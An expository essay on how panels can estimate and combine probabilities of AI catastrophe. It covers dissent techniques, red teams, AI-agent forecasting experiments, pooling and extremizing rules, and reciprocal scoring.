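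Later studies had conflicting results on which form of conflict is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. This time devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, but those groups took longer to finish their plans. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left companies in a better long-term position than either devil's advocacy or consensus. Its participants were also the most satisfied, contrary to earlier results.

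The advantage of conflict over no conflict looks more dependable. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk summarise past research as showing that both techniques improve group performance compared with relying on an expert's advice without conflict.

However, a group can list excellent assumptions about AI and still turn them into a poor estimate, so writing a good business plan doesn't show that a group can estimate probabilities accurately. Some early studies came closer to forecasting by having people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues, but they are among the least conclusive. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, call the findings from these studies equivocal, and their own results suggested that the order in which people saw the material may have affected the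 comparison.

### Real and pretended dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that a role-player can replace a sincere dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of Nemeth's experiments, in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case. Participants saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people, but the researchers had written them in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that compensation should be low, and the third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, and others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both versions.

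Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for their original view instead of exploring other possibilities. The arguments were the same, so the difference must have come from how people reacted to someone they knew was acting. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that sincere disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, and that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

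One possible explanation is that people dismiss a devil's advocate whose real opinion they don't know. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with three kinds of advocate. One believed the assigned view, one believed the opposite, and one kept their own view private. The researchers also counted and rated people's solutions, rather than only their thoughts. The authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates.

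Even an advocate who believed the assigned position did worse. If this carries over to forecasting, a panel that has a real pessimist should let them speak for themselves rather than appoint them official critic. But none of these measures is accuracy, and people who think of more solutions don't necessarily come closer to the right probability.

### Arguing with yourself

People can also act as their own devil's advocate. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in two experiments with 150 participants (*Considering the opposite*, 1984). The first was about how people judge new evidence on the death penalty. People on each side tend to find flaws in studies that contradict them and accept studies that agree with them. The researchers asked some participants to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had gone against them. This reduced the bias more than asking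 people to be fair. The researchers found a similar benefit in the second experiment, where people tested their impressions of someone's personality.

An optimist could use this technique when reading a reassuring safety test of an AI model, and a pessimist when reading an alarming one. This should make both judge evidence more even-handedly, but Lord and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's probabilities improved.

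Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, measured numerical accuracy. They asked 101 students in Basel for the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then unexpectedly asked for a second estimate of each. About half the students just guessed again. The others had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and give an alternative. The researchers averaged each student's two answers. For comparison, they also took the first answers of the students who had argued with themselves and averaged them with other students' first answers.

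| First estimate averaged with | How often the two bracketed the truth | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated guess | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| The same person's opposed guess | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| Another person's guess | 17.6% | 7.1% |

When students argued against their own first guess and then guessed again, the second guess improved accuracy a little over half as much as another person's guess did. About 72% of these students became more accurate, and 24% became less accurate.

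Even this modest result depends on how you measure improvement. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, noticed that students who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with under 1% for those who argued with themselves. Herzog and Hertwig had taken each student's median improvement across the 40 dates, and the repeated answers, which counted as zero improvement, lowered that median. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. The error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years, so by this measure, telling students to argue with themselves added nothing.

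Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accept in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, that the advantage depends on the measure, but they argue that people's reluctance to change an answer is real and that an accuracy measure can reasonably include it. That is a fair point about individuals, but for a panel it matters more whether the crowd's answer improves. *From inner diversity to outer crowds*, a reanalysis of several such datasets, found that instructions of this kind made the crowd's average accuracy worse.

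The instructions may be part of the problem. Gaertig and Simmons found in *The Psychology of Second Guesses* that the benefit of a second guess depends on whether people must first say if their original guess was too high or too low. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing*, people often sense that they have misjudged and correct themselves in the right direction, but having to state the direction first can cancel the gain. Herzog and Hertwig's instructions included this step.

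People can also average their first guess with a second one made as someone they often disagree with. *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2020) reports five experiments on this with 6,425 people. Averaging the two guesses helped more when people imagined a friend they disagreed with than when they imagined one they agreed with or just guessed again. But imagining a disagreeing friend made people less accurate when the right answer was near the end of the scale, as with the share of American adults who own a mobile phone, which is 95%, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*.

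Another team reanalysed the data and found no overall benefit. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports a possible explanation from three further experiments with 2,884 people, in which the technique improved estimates on hard questions but worsened them on easier ones.

The risk of AI catastrophe is hard to estimate, but it may also be close to zero. Whether an optimist becomes more accurate by averaging in an imagined pessimist's estimate depends on the true risk, which the optimist doesn't know. Suppose an optimist says 1%, imagines a pessimistic friend who says 50%, and averages the two to get 25.5%. If the true risk is 40%, the optimist's error falls from 39 percentage points to 14.5. If it is 2%, the error rises from 1 point to 23.5.

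### Red teams in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have used organised dissent for decades, partly because their failures do so much harm. Two well-known American cases involved numbers that people could later check.

In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of the Soviet Union. The organisers chose people who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA's analysts did. Team B suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. When Team B found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it treated this as a sign that the system might be secret. Team B's members were authentic dissenters, so sincerity evidently doesn't keep a red team from exaggerating, especially when the organisers choose members for their conclusions.

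The second case is from 2011, when American officials were deciding whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. Some CIA analysts put the chance that he was there as high as 95%. A red team reviewed the evidence, and its lowest estimate was about 40%. Bin Laden was there, so the average of those two estimates, 67.5%, would have had a worse Brier score (0.11) than 95% alone (0.0025).

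In both cases the red team's number was further from the truth, and it erred in the direction the team's task favored. The two cases show that this can happen, but they can't establish how often, since people remember the dramatic ones.

### Giving AI models opposing roles

AI models could make this research much easier, because one model can play both an optimist and a pessimist on hundreds of questions. No published experiment appears to have done this and scored the resulting forecasts, but several from 2026 come close.

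In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) gave 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket to groups of AI agents, all running on the same Claude model. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.159 when three agents forecast separately and the researchers combined their answers, 0.170 when the agents criticised and revised one another's forecasts, and 0.181 when they had to keep going until they agreed. Mutual criticism left miscalibration unchanged at 0.020 but reduced discrimination from 0.110 to 0.100.

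These differences could be due to chance. The researchers calculate that it would take roughly 2,000 questions to confirm the gap between separate forecasts and mutual criticism. Also, nobody told the agents to be optimistic or pessimistic. Still, the results show no sign that criticism helped, and copies of one model may make mostly the same errors, which would leave them little to correct in each other.

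Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when a person can be sure of benefiting from a second forecaster whose quality they don't know. In their basic model, the condition is

shared error < second forecaster's link with the truth × noise share of the person's estimates

Shared error and the link with the truth are both covariances. If the link is at least 0.4 and half the variation in the person's estimates is noise, the shared error must be below 0.2. Opposite errors make the shared error negative, so the condition holds as long as the second forecaster tracks the truth at all. This is the best mathematical case for recruiting someone with opposite biases. A role-player's estimates may not track the truth, because they may be chosen only to fit the role.

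In real forecasting data, Byun and Wilder found that people and AI models tended to make errors in the same direction. Prompts asking the model to focus on what others might have missed made the errors less alike, but didn't consistently remove the overlap. One of their prompts told the model to act as a deliberate contrarian.

Other evidence suggests that an AI's estimate is easy to shift. When Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, warned OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46%. A single sentence of encouraging background raised models' estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points, and a discouraging one lowered them by 7 to 10. Some of this shift is reasonable, since a founder's experience, for example, is relevant to whether a company succeeds. The scenarios had no known outcomes, so we can't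 tell whether any of these changes made the models more accurate.

Cho and Koshiyama also report that 14 of 16 models were optimistic and two pessimistic, but their measure doesn't quite support this. They prompted each model separately for the chances of success and failure, added the two and subtracted 100. A model scores +10 whether it puts success at 60% and failure at 50% or the reverse, so the score detects inconsistent estimates, not necessarily optimism.

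### Should a red team's number count?

One objection to red teams is that they push estimates towards whichever side they are assigned. Suppose four panelists each say 2%, and a red team that must argue for danger says 30%. The average of the five numbers is 7.6%. If the same red team had been told to argue for safety and said 0.1%, the average would have been 1.6%. The averages differ only because the organiser assigned the red team a different side.

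The natural reply is to use the red team's arguments and leave its number out of the average. This works because the success of an attack can be informative even when its direction isn't. Suppose the panel has one main argument for safety, which it considers 90% likely to be sound. It puts the risk at 1% if the argument is sound and 11% if it isn't, so its overall estimate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

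Suppose a red team now attacks the argument, and would report a serious flaw 80% of the time if the argument is unsound and 20% of the time if it is sound. If it reports a flaw, the chance that the argument is unsound rises from 10% to 31%, and the risk estimate rises to 4.1%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.7%, and the estimate falls to 1.3%. A red team assigned to argue for danger can therefore make the panel less worried if it tries hard to find a flaw and fails.

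A red team's effect on accuracy depends on whether the panel knows how good the team is. A team of brilliant debaters might produce a convincing attack 80% of the time whether or not the argument it attacks is sound, in which case the attack should not change the panel's estimate. Panelists who forget this will drift towards the red team's assigned side, as like-minded groups do when they hear one-sided arguments. A second red team attacking the case for danger would help, and so would asking each team to report the attacks that failed.

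Some AI forecasting systems already separate arguments from numbers. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), several agents research a question independently, and a supervising agent looks for disagreements in their reasoning. It then searches for facts that would resolve them, such as a base rate or a claim that one agent got wrong, rather than settling on a compromise number itself. A human panel could do the same with a red team's objections, though many objections about AI catastrophe can't be resolved by looking up a fact.

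With only one red team and no answer to check, a panel would do better to have its members write down private estimates, hear the red team's attack, revise privately, and average only the numbers people believe, leaving out any that were assigned. Leaving out assigned numbers isn't always best, since the opposite anchors in *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* improved the crowd's average.

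## How should the two camps' probabilities be combined?

A panel that has collected its members' honest estimates still needs a rule for combining them. The right rule depends on how the estimates arose, and nobody knows exactly how the estimates of AI risk arose. When the camps are far apart, the choice of rule can change the combined estimate sixfold. Publishing both camps' estimates and the results of two rules is therefore safer than publishing a single number.

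### Five rules applied to the same figures

The table applies five common pooling rules to an imaginary panel of five people, who put a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 40%, and to three pairs of real medians, one from each camp. Each median counts as one forecaster. Two pairs come from the XPT, where superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for AI extinction and 2.13% for AI catastrophe, and experts gave 3% and 12%. The third pair is the final medians of the skeptic group (0.12%) and the concerned group (20%) in the 2023 study.

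| Rule | Panel of five | AI extinction | AI catastrophe | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1.69% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.2% | 1.69% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 8.7% | 1.69% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 1.07% | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.11% | 1.3% | 0.23% |

(With only two estimates, the median is the midpoint and there is nothing to trim, so the first three rules agree.)

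The median is the middle estimate, so one extreme answer hardly moves it. The XPT's organisers reported medians. Metaculus also uses a median for its community prediction, which gives recent forecasts more weight and has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

A median can be unstable when a panel has two camps and few people in between. The 2023 study had 11 people on each side. If the most worried skeptic had said 1% and the least worried member of the concerned group 10%, the median of all 22 would have been 5.5%. Removing one concerned participant would have lowered it to 1%, while removing one skeptic instead would have raised it to 10%.

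A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a version for probabilities called the trimmed opinion pool. Trimming removes typing errors and absurd answers, but it can also remove a whole camp. If only two of 20 panelists are worried about AI, trimming a tenth from each end discards both of their estimates.

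When the risk is small, the highest estimates dominate the arithmetic mean. In the imaginary panel, the 40% estimate contributes 8 of the average's 8.7 percentage points. In the 2023 study, the average would still have been 10% if the skeptics had lowered their median from 0.12% to zero.

The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p), and then takes

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

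Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging on the log-odds scale, where errors by equal factors in opposite directions almost cancel when the risk is small. It is also less distorted than the arithmetic mean by people who say 50% because they have no idea. If four panelists say 1% and a fifth says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 10.8% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.5%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) pools five runs of an AI system and records a failed run as 50%. When the system is about 95% confident, one failed run lowers the arithmetic mean by about nine percentage points and the log-odds average by about four.

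The weakness of the geometric mean is that very low estimates dominate it. If the skeptics in the 2023 study had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the geometric mean would have fallen tenfold, to 0.17%. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, and seven of the 163 XPT forecasters gave zero for extinction from AI. Organisers have to replace the zeros with a small positive number, and their choice affects the result. Replacing those seven zeros with one in a hundred million instead of one in a million would lower the pooled estimate by about 18%.

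*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) shows that, on the logarithmic score, neither the geometric nor the arithmetic mean can do worse than the panel's members do on average. The guarantee also holds for a family of averages between the two, but not for rules that take the lowest or highest estimate. Someone may have good reasons to adopt the most alarming estimate as a precaution, but greater accuracy is not a reason to do so.

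Extremizing multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor γ above 1:

extremized log-odds = γ × average log-odds

Extremizing pushes the combined probability further from 50%. For both XPT questions, a factor of 1.5 gives a result below both camps' medians. There is still a serious argument for extremizing, but it depends on what evidence the forecasters have.

### When each mean is exactly right

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out what must be true of two forecasts for each pooling rule to give the correct answer. They then check their results by simulating those situations.

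The arithmetic mean is right when one of several alternatives applies and each forecast gives the probability under one of them. Suppose either the skeptics or the concerned group have the right picture of how the world works, and you consider the two equally likely. The chance of existential catastrophe is then

0.5 × 0.12% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.1%

If you are 90% sure that the skeptics' picture is right, the combined probability is 2.1%. Anyone who gives the concerned group's picture at least a one-in-ten chance can't consistently hold a combined probability below 2%, however low the skeptics' figure is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a similar case, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you don't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

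The geometric mean of odds is right in different circumstances. It works if both forecasters are repeating the same evidence, although any average would then work. It also works if both started at 50%, have separate evidence, and overstate its strength by a factor of two on the log-odds scale. The log-odds from separate evidence should be added, but each forecaster's stated log-odds are twice what they should be, so the correct total equals the average of the stated values.

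The disagreement between the 2023 groups looks more like a choice between two worldviews, which favours taking the arithmetic mean across the camps. People within a camp share most of their assumptions and may differ mainly through noise, which favours a median or a geometric mean. The 10.1% in the table is accordingly the arithmetic mean of the two camps' medians. But the argument for combining them this way assumes that one camp is right, and both could be wrong.

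### People, camps or arguments?

The figures so far give each camp equal weight. Giving each person equal weight changes them considerably, because, as Hadshar reports, 88 superforecasters and only 29 AI experts answered the question about AI extinction. If everyone had given their own camp's median, the results would be

| | Equal weight per camp | Equal weight per person |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.69% | 1.03% |
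| Geometric mean of odds | 1.07% | 0.64% |
| Median | 1.69% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters have 75% of the weight in the right-hand column. Under this simplification the middle person is a superforecaster, so the median would be the same whatever higher figure the experts had given. The real median of all 117 people would be somewhat above 0.38%, because half the superforecasters were above that figure too.

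Weighting each person equally makes sense if each brings separate information, which is doubtful here. Hadshar describes superforecasters as a relatively small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so the 88 superforecasters provide far less information than 88 independent forecasters would. Also, if the organisers had found 60 more AI experts, the average would have risen without anyone learning anything about AI.

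Equal weight per camp avoids this problem but lets whoever defines the camps influence the result. If the organisers split the superforecasters into those with and without technical training, and each group had a median of 0.38%, the arithmetic mean would fall from 1.69% to 1.25%. The average of the two camps would also have been higher if the 2023 study's researchers had looked for concerned participants with estimates above 30% instead of above 10%. The pooled 10.1% therefore partly reflects how they chose participants, and shouldn't be taken as the typical view of informed people.

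Balancing the camps also balances only the trait that separates them, which was expertise in the XPT and belief about AI risk in the 2023 study. An organiser who wanted equal numbers of dispositional optimists and pessimists would first need to measure participants' dispositions with a questionnaire.

A panel could instead give equal weight to each independent argument. Suppose eight of ten panelists say 0.2% because they all think AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, an argument several XPT teams made. Another says 5% because safety research is falling behind, and the last says 2% because governments will struggle to regulate AI in time. Averaging across panelists gives 0.86%, while averaging across arguments gives 2.4%. In principle this is the best of the three approaches, because repeating an argument adds no evidence. But people have several reasons for their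 estimates, and an organiser can change the result by splitting one argument into two.

Conditional forecasts are a more modest way to separate arguments. After the XPT, the organisers asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (Only some participants answered, so the starting figures differ from the main results.) The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six. So some of the disagreement was about timing, and a panel could pool its estimates of timing and of danger separately. The follow-up question defined extinction less precisely, which may account for part of the change.

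### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

In 2010 the statisticians Ranjan and Gneiting showed that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated if the forecasts differ. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) build on this result in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* and explain that the average is typically not extreme enough.

The reason is that an average doesn't add up separate evidence. Imagine a town where it rains on half of all days. Two forecasters each have their own instrument, which is right 80% of the time, and the instruments' mistakes are unrelated. Each forecaster says 80% or 20% every day, and both are perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, so does their average. But two independent instruments are pointing to rain, and it actually rains on

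0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%

of those days. When both say 20%, it rains on 6% of days. When they disagree, the average of 50% is correct.

If the averaged forecasts were calibrated, their expected Brier score would be 0.189. Their actual score is better, at 0.131. The difference of 0.058 is exactly twice the average variance between the two forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that this relationship holds for a wide class of scores, so calibrated forecasters who disagree more have a more underconfident average. Disagreement also makes the average more accurate.

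Researchers can correct the problem if they have past results. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) passes the average through an adjustable curve with two settings. When both settings are 1, the average doesn't change, and other values push it towards the extremes or towards the middle. Researchers choose the settings by comparing old forecasts with what happened, which they can do for rain but not for AI catastrophe.

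All of this assumes that the individual forecasters are calibrated. *Forecast combinations* describes work by Hora showing that when individuals are overconfident, their average can be better calibrated than they are. If they are also similar to one another, the average may stay overconfident. The final medians of the 2023 groups were so far apart that at least one group was probably badly calibrated, so the finding that averages are too cautious may not apply to them.

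### The case for extremizing

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for moving an average probability away from 50%. One is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who would say 1% after careful thought may mistakenly say 10%, but can't make an equally large error downwards, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. This pull doesn't affect the median and arguably doesn't affect the average of log-odds.

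The other reason is that people can have separate evidence, as in the rain example. If ten people each say 60% based on separate evidence, someone who had all of it would be much more confident. Starting from even odds, each person's evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5, and doing that ten times gives 98%.

Extremizing has done well in practice. Satopää and colleagues (2014) used forecasts of geopolitical questions to estimate how far the average log-odds should be extremized, and Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that extremizing improved averaged forecasts of international events. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, because no single body of information could have produced it. They conclude that the average should move away from the "marginal mean", which for a yes-or-no event is its base rate.

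The usual formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, but in theory it should push them away from the base rate. The two adjustments are the same for events that happen about half the time, but for rare events they can move a forecast in opposite directions.

### Why extremizing is risky here

Lichtendahl and colleagues use the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 30% there is a bold prediction of rain. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence both say 30%. Tammet and colleagues give the correct combination when both started from the same probability π:

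combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

If both forecasters started from a probability π of 10%, the combined forecast is 62%, because each found a separate reason to go above 10%. Extremizing the usual way, by a factor of 2, assumes that both started at 50% and gives 16%, which lowers the forecast when the two reasons together should raise it.

AI extinction has no base rate, and the combined probability depends heavily on the probability the camps started from. The table uses the same formula to combine the XPT medians of 0.38% and 3%, on the generous assumption that the camps shared no evidence.

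| Probability both camps started from | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.01% | 54% |

If both camps started with a 0.01% probability of extinction, because species rarely die out in any given century, then superforecasters found evidence that multiplied the odds by 38, and experts found evidence that multiplied them by 309. If those were separate sets of evidence, combining them would make extinction more likely than not. If both camps started at 50%, both found strong evidence of safety. Neither figure is credible, but the table shows that an extremizer who pushes 1.07% down to 0.11% assumes, without saying so, that what the camps learned reassured them.

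Shared evidence weakens the case for extremizing further. Lichtendahl and colleagues illustrate this with loans. Two experts and a decision maker start out considering every default rate equally likely. Each expert then sees two past borrowers. The first sees two defaults and estimates a 75% chance of default. The second sees one default and one repayment and estimates 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

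If the two samples contain four different borrowers, three of whom defaulted, the correct combined forecast is 66.7%. The decision maker should then extremize, moving the average further from the starting point of 50%. But if one of the defaulters appears in both samples, there were only three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and the correct forecast is 60%. The decision maker should then move the average towards 50%, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing.

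They also give a formula for larger groups. If k forecasters are equally well informed and their information has a correlation of ρ, the total weight on their forecasts, on a scale similar to log-odds, is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A total weight above 1 moves the combined estimate further from the base rate than the average forecast. For ten forecasters, the total is 10 if their information is unrelated, 1.8 if its correlation (ρ) is 0.5, and 1.1 if ρ is 0.9. XPT participants read the same background material and each other's reasoning for months, so their correlation was probably high.

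The usual formula is also risky because it changes small probabilities far more, proportionally. A factor of 1.5 changes 60% only to 65%, but it changes 1% to 0.1%, and 0.01% to 0.0001%. A factor that researchers fitted to geopolitical questions, where most forecasts are not so close to zero, could be harmless for those questions but drastically lower small estimates of AI risk.

Under the logarithmic score, an estimate of 0.11% gains about 0.01 over an estimate of 1.07% if AI doesn't cause extinction and loses about 2.25 if it does. Extremizing therefore improves the expected score only if the true risk is below about 0.43%, which would mean the superforecasters' 0.38% was roughly right or too high. Anyone confident of that doesn't need to pool the two camps' estimates.

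Analysts may also be tempted to choose the factor that gives a welcome answer. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises this objection even to ordinary extremizing, because the factor is one more number for the analyst to pick. Lichtendahl and colleagues could fit their own method to more than a million mortgage records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophe. A panel therefore has no honest way to choose the factor and should leave it at 1.

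### Choosing the best forecasters

A different approach is to pool only the forecasters with the best records. The clearest recent evidence comes from Metaculus's tournaments between AI forecasting bots and professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A score of zero would mean equal accuracy. On this scale, the ten best bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 0.3% lower than the professionals did, and the full set of bots gave it one 11% lower. (The ten-bot team's deficit was far too small to rule out chance.)

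In the previous spring's tournament, Metaculus ranked 173 bots on one set of questions and tested teams of them on 99 others, so that bots couldn't earn a place through luck on the test questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. Adding members therefore helped only while the extra members were good. Metaculus suggests testing teams whose members are strong and complementary.

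This works because the bots had a qualifying round of 198 scored questions, all with answers within months. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing comparable. Organisers could use the 38 XPT questions with known answers, but accuracy on those barely correlated with estimates of long-run risk, so choosing the most accurate people would hardly change the pooled estimate. Choosing people by their accuracy on the four AI questions would favour the experts and move the estimate towards 3%, while choosing them by reciprocal score would lower it.

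An organiser can therefore raise or lower the combined estimate by choosing which test to select forecasters with. Selecting forecasters is still worthwhile for questions about AI progress, where a good record on last year's questions is relevant to next year's. For questions about catastrophe, it would be better to remove only people who clearly misunderstood the question, without looking at which side they were on.

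### What a panel should publish

Before anyone makes a forecast, the organisers should write down the exact outcome and date, the pooling rules, how they will handle estimates of zero, and how they will weight people and camps. This stops them from choosing a rule after seeing the result it would give. Panelists then give estimates privately, exchange arguments, and revise their estimates privately.

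The organisers should publish each camp's distribution before any combined figure. They should report at least the number of people, the lowest, median and highest estimates, and the lower and upper quartiles. A single average can hide the difference between a camp in which everyone says about 3% and one in which half say 0.1% and half say 20%.

They should then pool the camps' estimates using both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds, and report the two results as a range. For the 2023 study, they would report a median of 0.12% for the 11 skeptics, a median of 20% for the 11 concerned participants, and a pooled estimate of 1.7% to 10%, depending on the rule. For AI extinction in the XPT, they would report medians of 0.38% and 3% and a pooled estimate of 1.1% to 1.7%.

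The range is not a margin of error. For small probabilities, the ratio between the two means depends only on the factor r by which the camps differ:

arithmetic mean / geometric mean ≈ (r + 1) / (2√r)

With an eightfold difference, the ratio is about 1.6, which is why the XPT range looks so narrow. The range shows only how much the combined estimate depends on the choice of rule, so the true risk could easily lie outside it, or outside both camps' estimates.

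Some decisions need a single number. A government dividing a budget among many risks has to compare them, and if it thinks either camp might be right, it can calculate the expected loss from a weighted arithmetic mean of the camps' probabilities. The weights should reflect how plausible officials find each camp, not its size.

Officials should instead use the spread between the camps' estimates when the choice of pooling rule would change the decision. Suppose a cheap safety measure is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1%, and an expensive one only if it is above 5%. Even the skeptics' 0.12% justifies the cheap measure, so officials can adopt it without pooling. The arithmetic mean of 10.1% would justify the expensive measure, but the geometric mean of 1.7% would not, so reporting only one of them would determine the decision. If officials see both camps' estimates, they can compare how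 harmful each mistake would be, or look for a smaller step that they could extend if evidence of danger grew.

Sometimes the camps agree about what to do even when they disagree about the risk. According to Hadshar, XPT participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of each. They differed only when the organisers asked after the tournament how to spend $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Experts still put AI first, but superforecasters put it second, behind nuclear weapons.

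## Can the combined estimate be checked before the outcome is known?

A panel's pooled estimate of AI risk can be only partly checked before the outcome is known. Waiting until 2100 is impractical, and a single outcome would reveal little about calibration anyway. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for the outcome, such as other forecasters' answers, a later panel's opinion, and forecasts by AI models. These can identify forecasters who are careless, inconsistent or wrong about other people's views, but they can't yet show whether 1% or 10% is closer to the true risk.

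### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates. In the method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), the organisers recruit people with strong records and split them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast. Once both teams have answered, the people who came closest earn the most. If one team's median for AI extinction is 0.5%, someone on the other team who predicted 0.6% does better than someone who predicted 5%, and both learn their results within days.

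When people have to guess each other's answers without communicating, their best guess is their own honest estimate, provided they expect the others to try hard to be accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls such an answer a Schelling point, meaning one that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters rewarded for agreeing could also settle on something other than their honest estimates. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century, who win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three give the same answer, none of them gains by switching alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, only 500 million is stable. The method therefore needs some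 conscientious forecasters, and the others must know that they are taking part.

Forecasters may also expect the other team to be biased. In the researchers' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and does best by submitting

forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

Suppose a forecaster wants both to report their own belief and to match the other team's forecast. If they think the other team is unbiased, the same number serves both aims and the forecast is honest. But a pessimist who believes 5%, expects a team of optimists to say 1%, and weights the two aims equally will submit 3%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. This doesn't help when the two camps already know they disagree.

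Private knowledge raises a similar problem, because a forecaster who uses it will give a different estimate from people who lack it. The researchers propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for a fact in an obscure article, but not for what an employee of an AI company has seen in an unreleased model.

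### Does it track accuracy on short questions?

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants in June 2021. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that prizes would go to the forecasters with the best Brier scores, others that they would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and others that a lottery would decide.

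On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. Brier scoring did slightly better on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts (−0.61 against −0.51).

Promising people a reciprocal score made them about as accurate as promising them an ordinary one, at least over four weeks. But using reciprocal scores to choose whom to believe only works if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well. Hadshar reports some evidence of this link for short-range questions and says it is unclear whether it extends to long-range ones.

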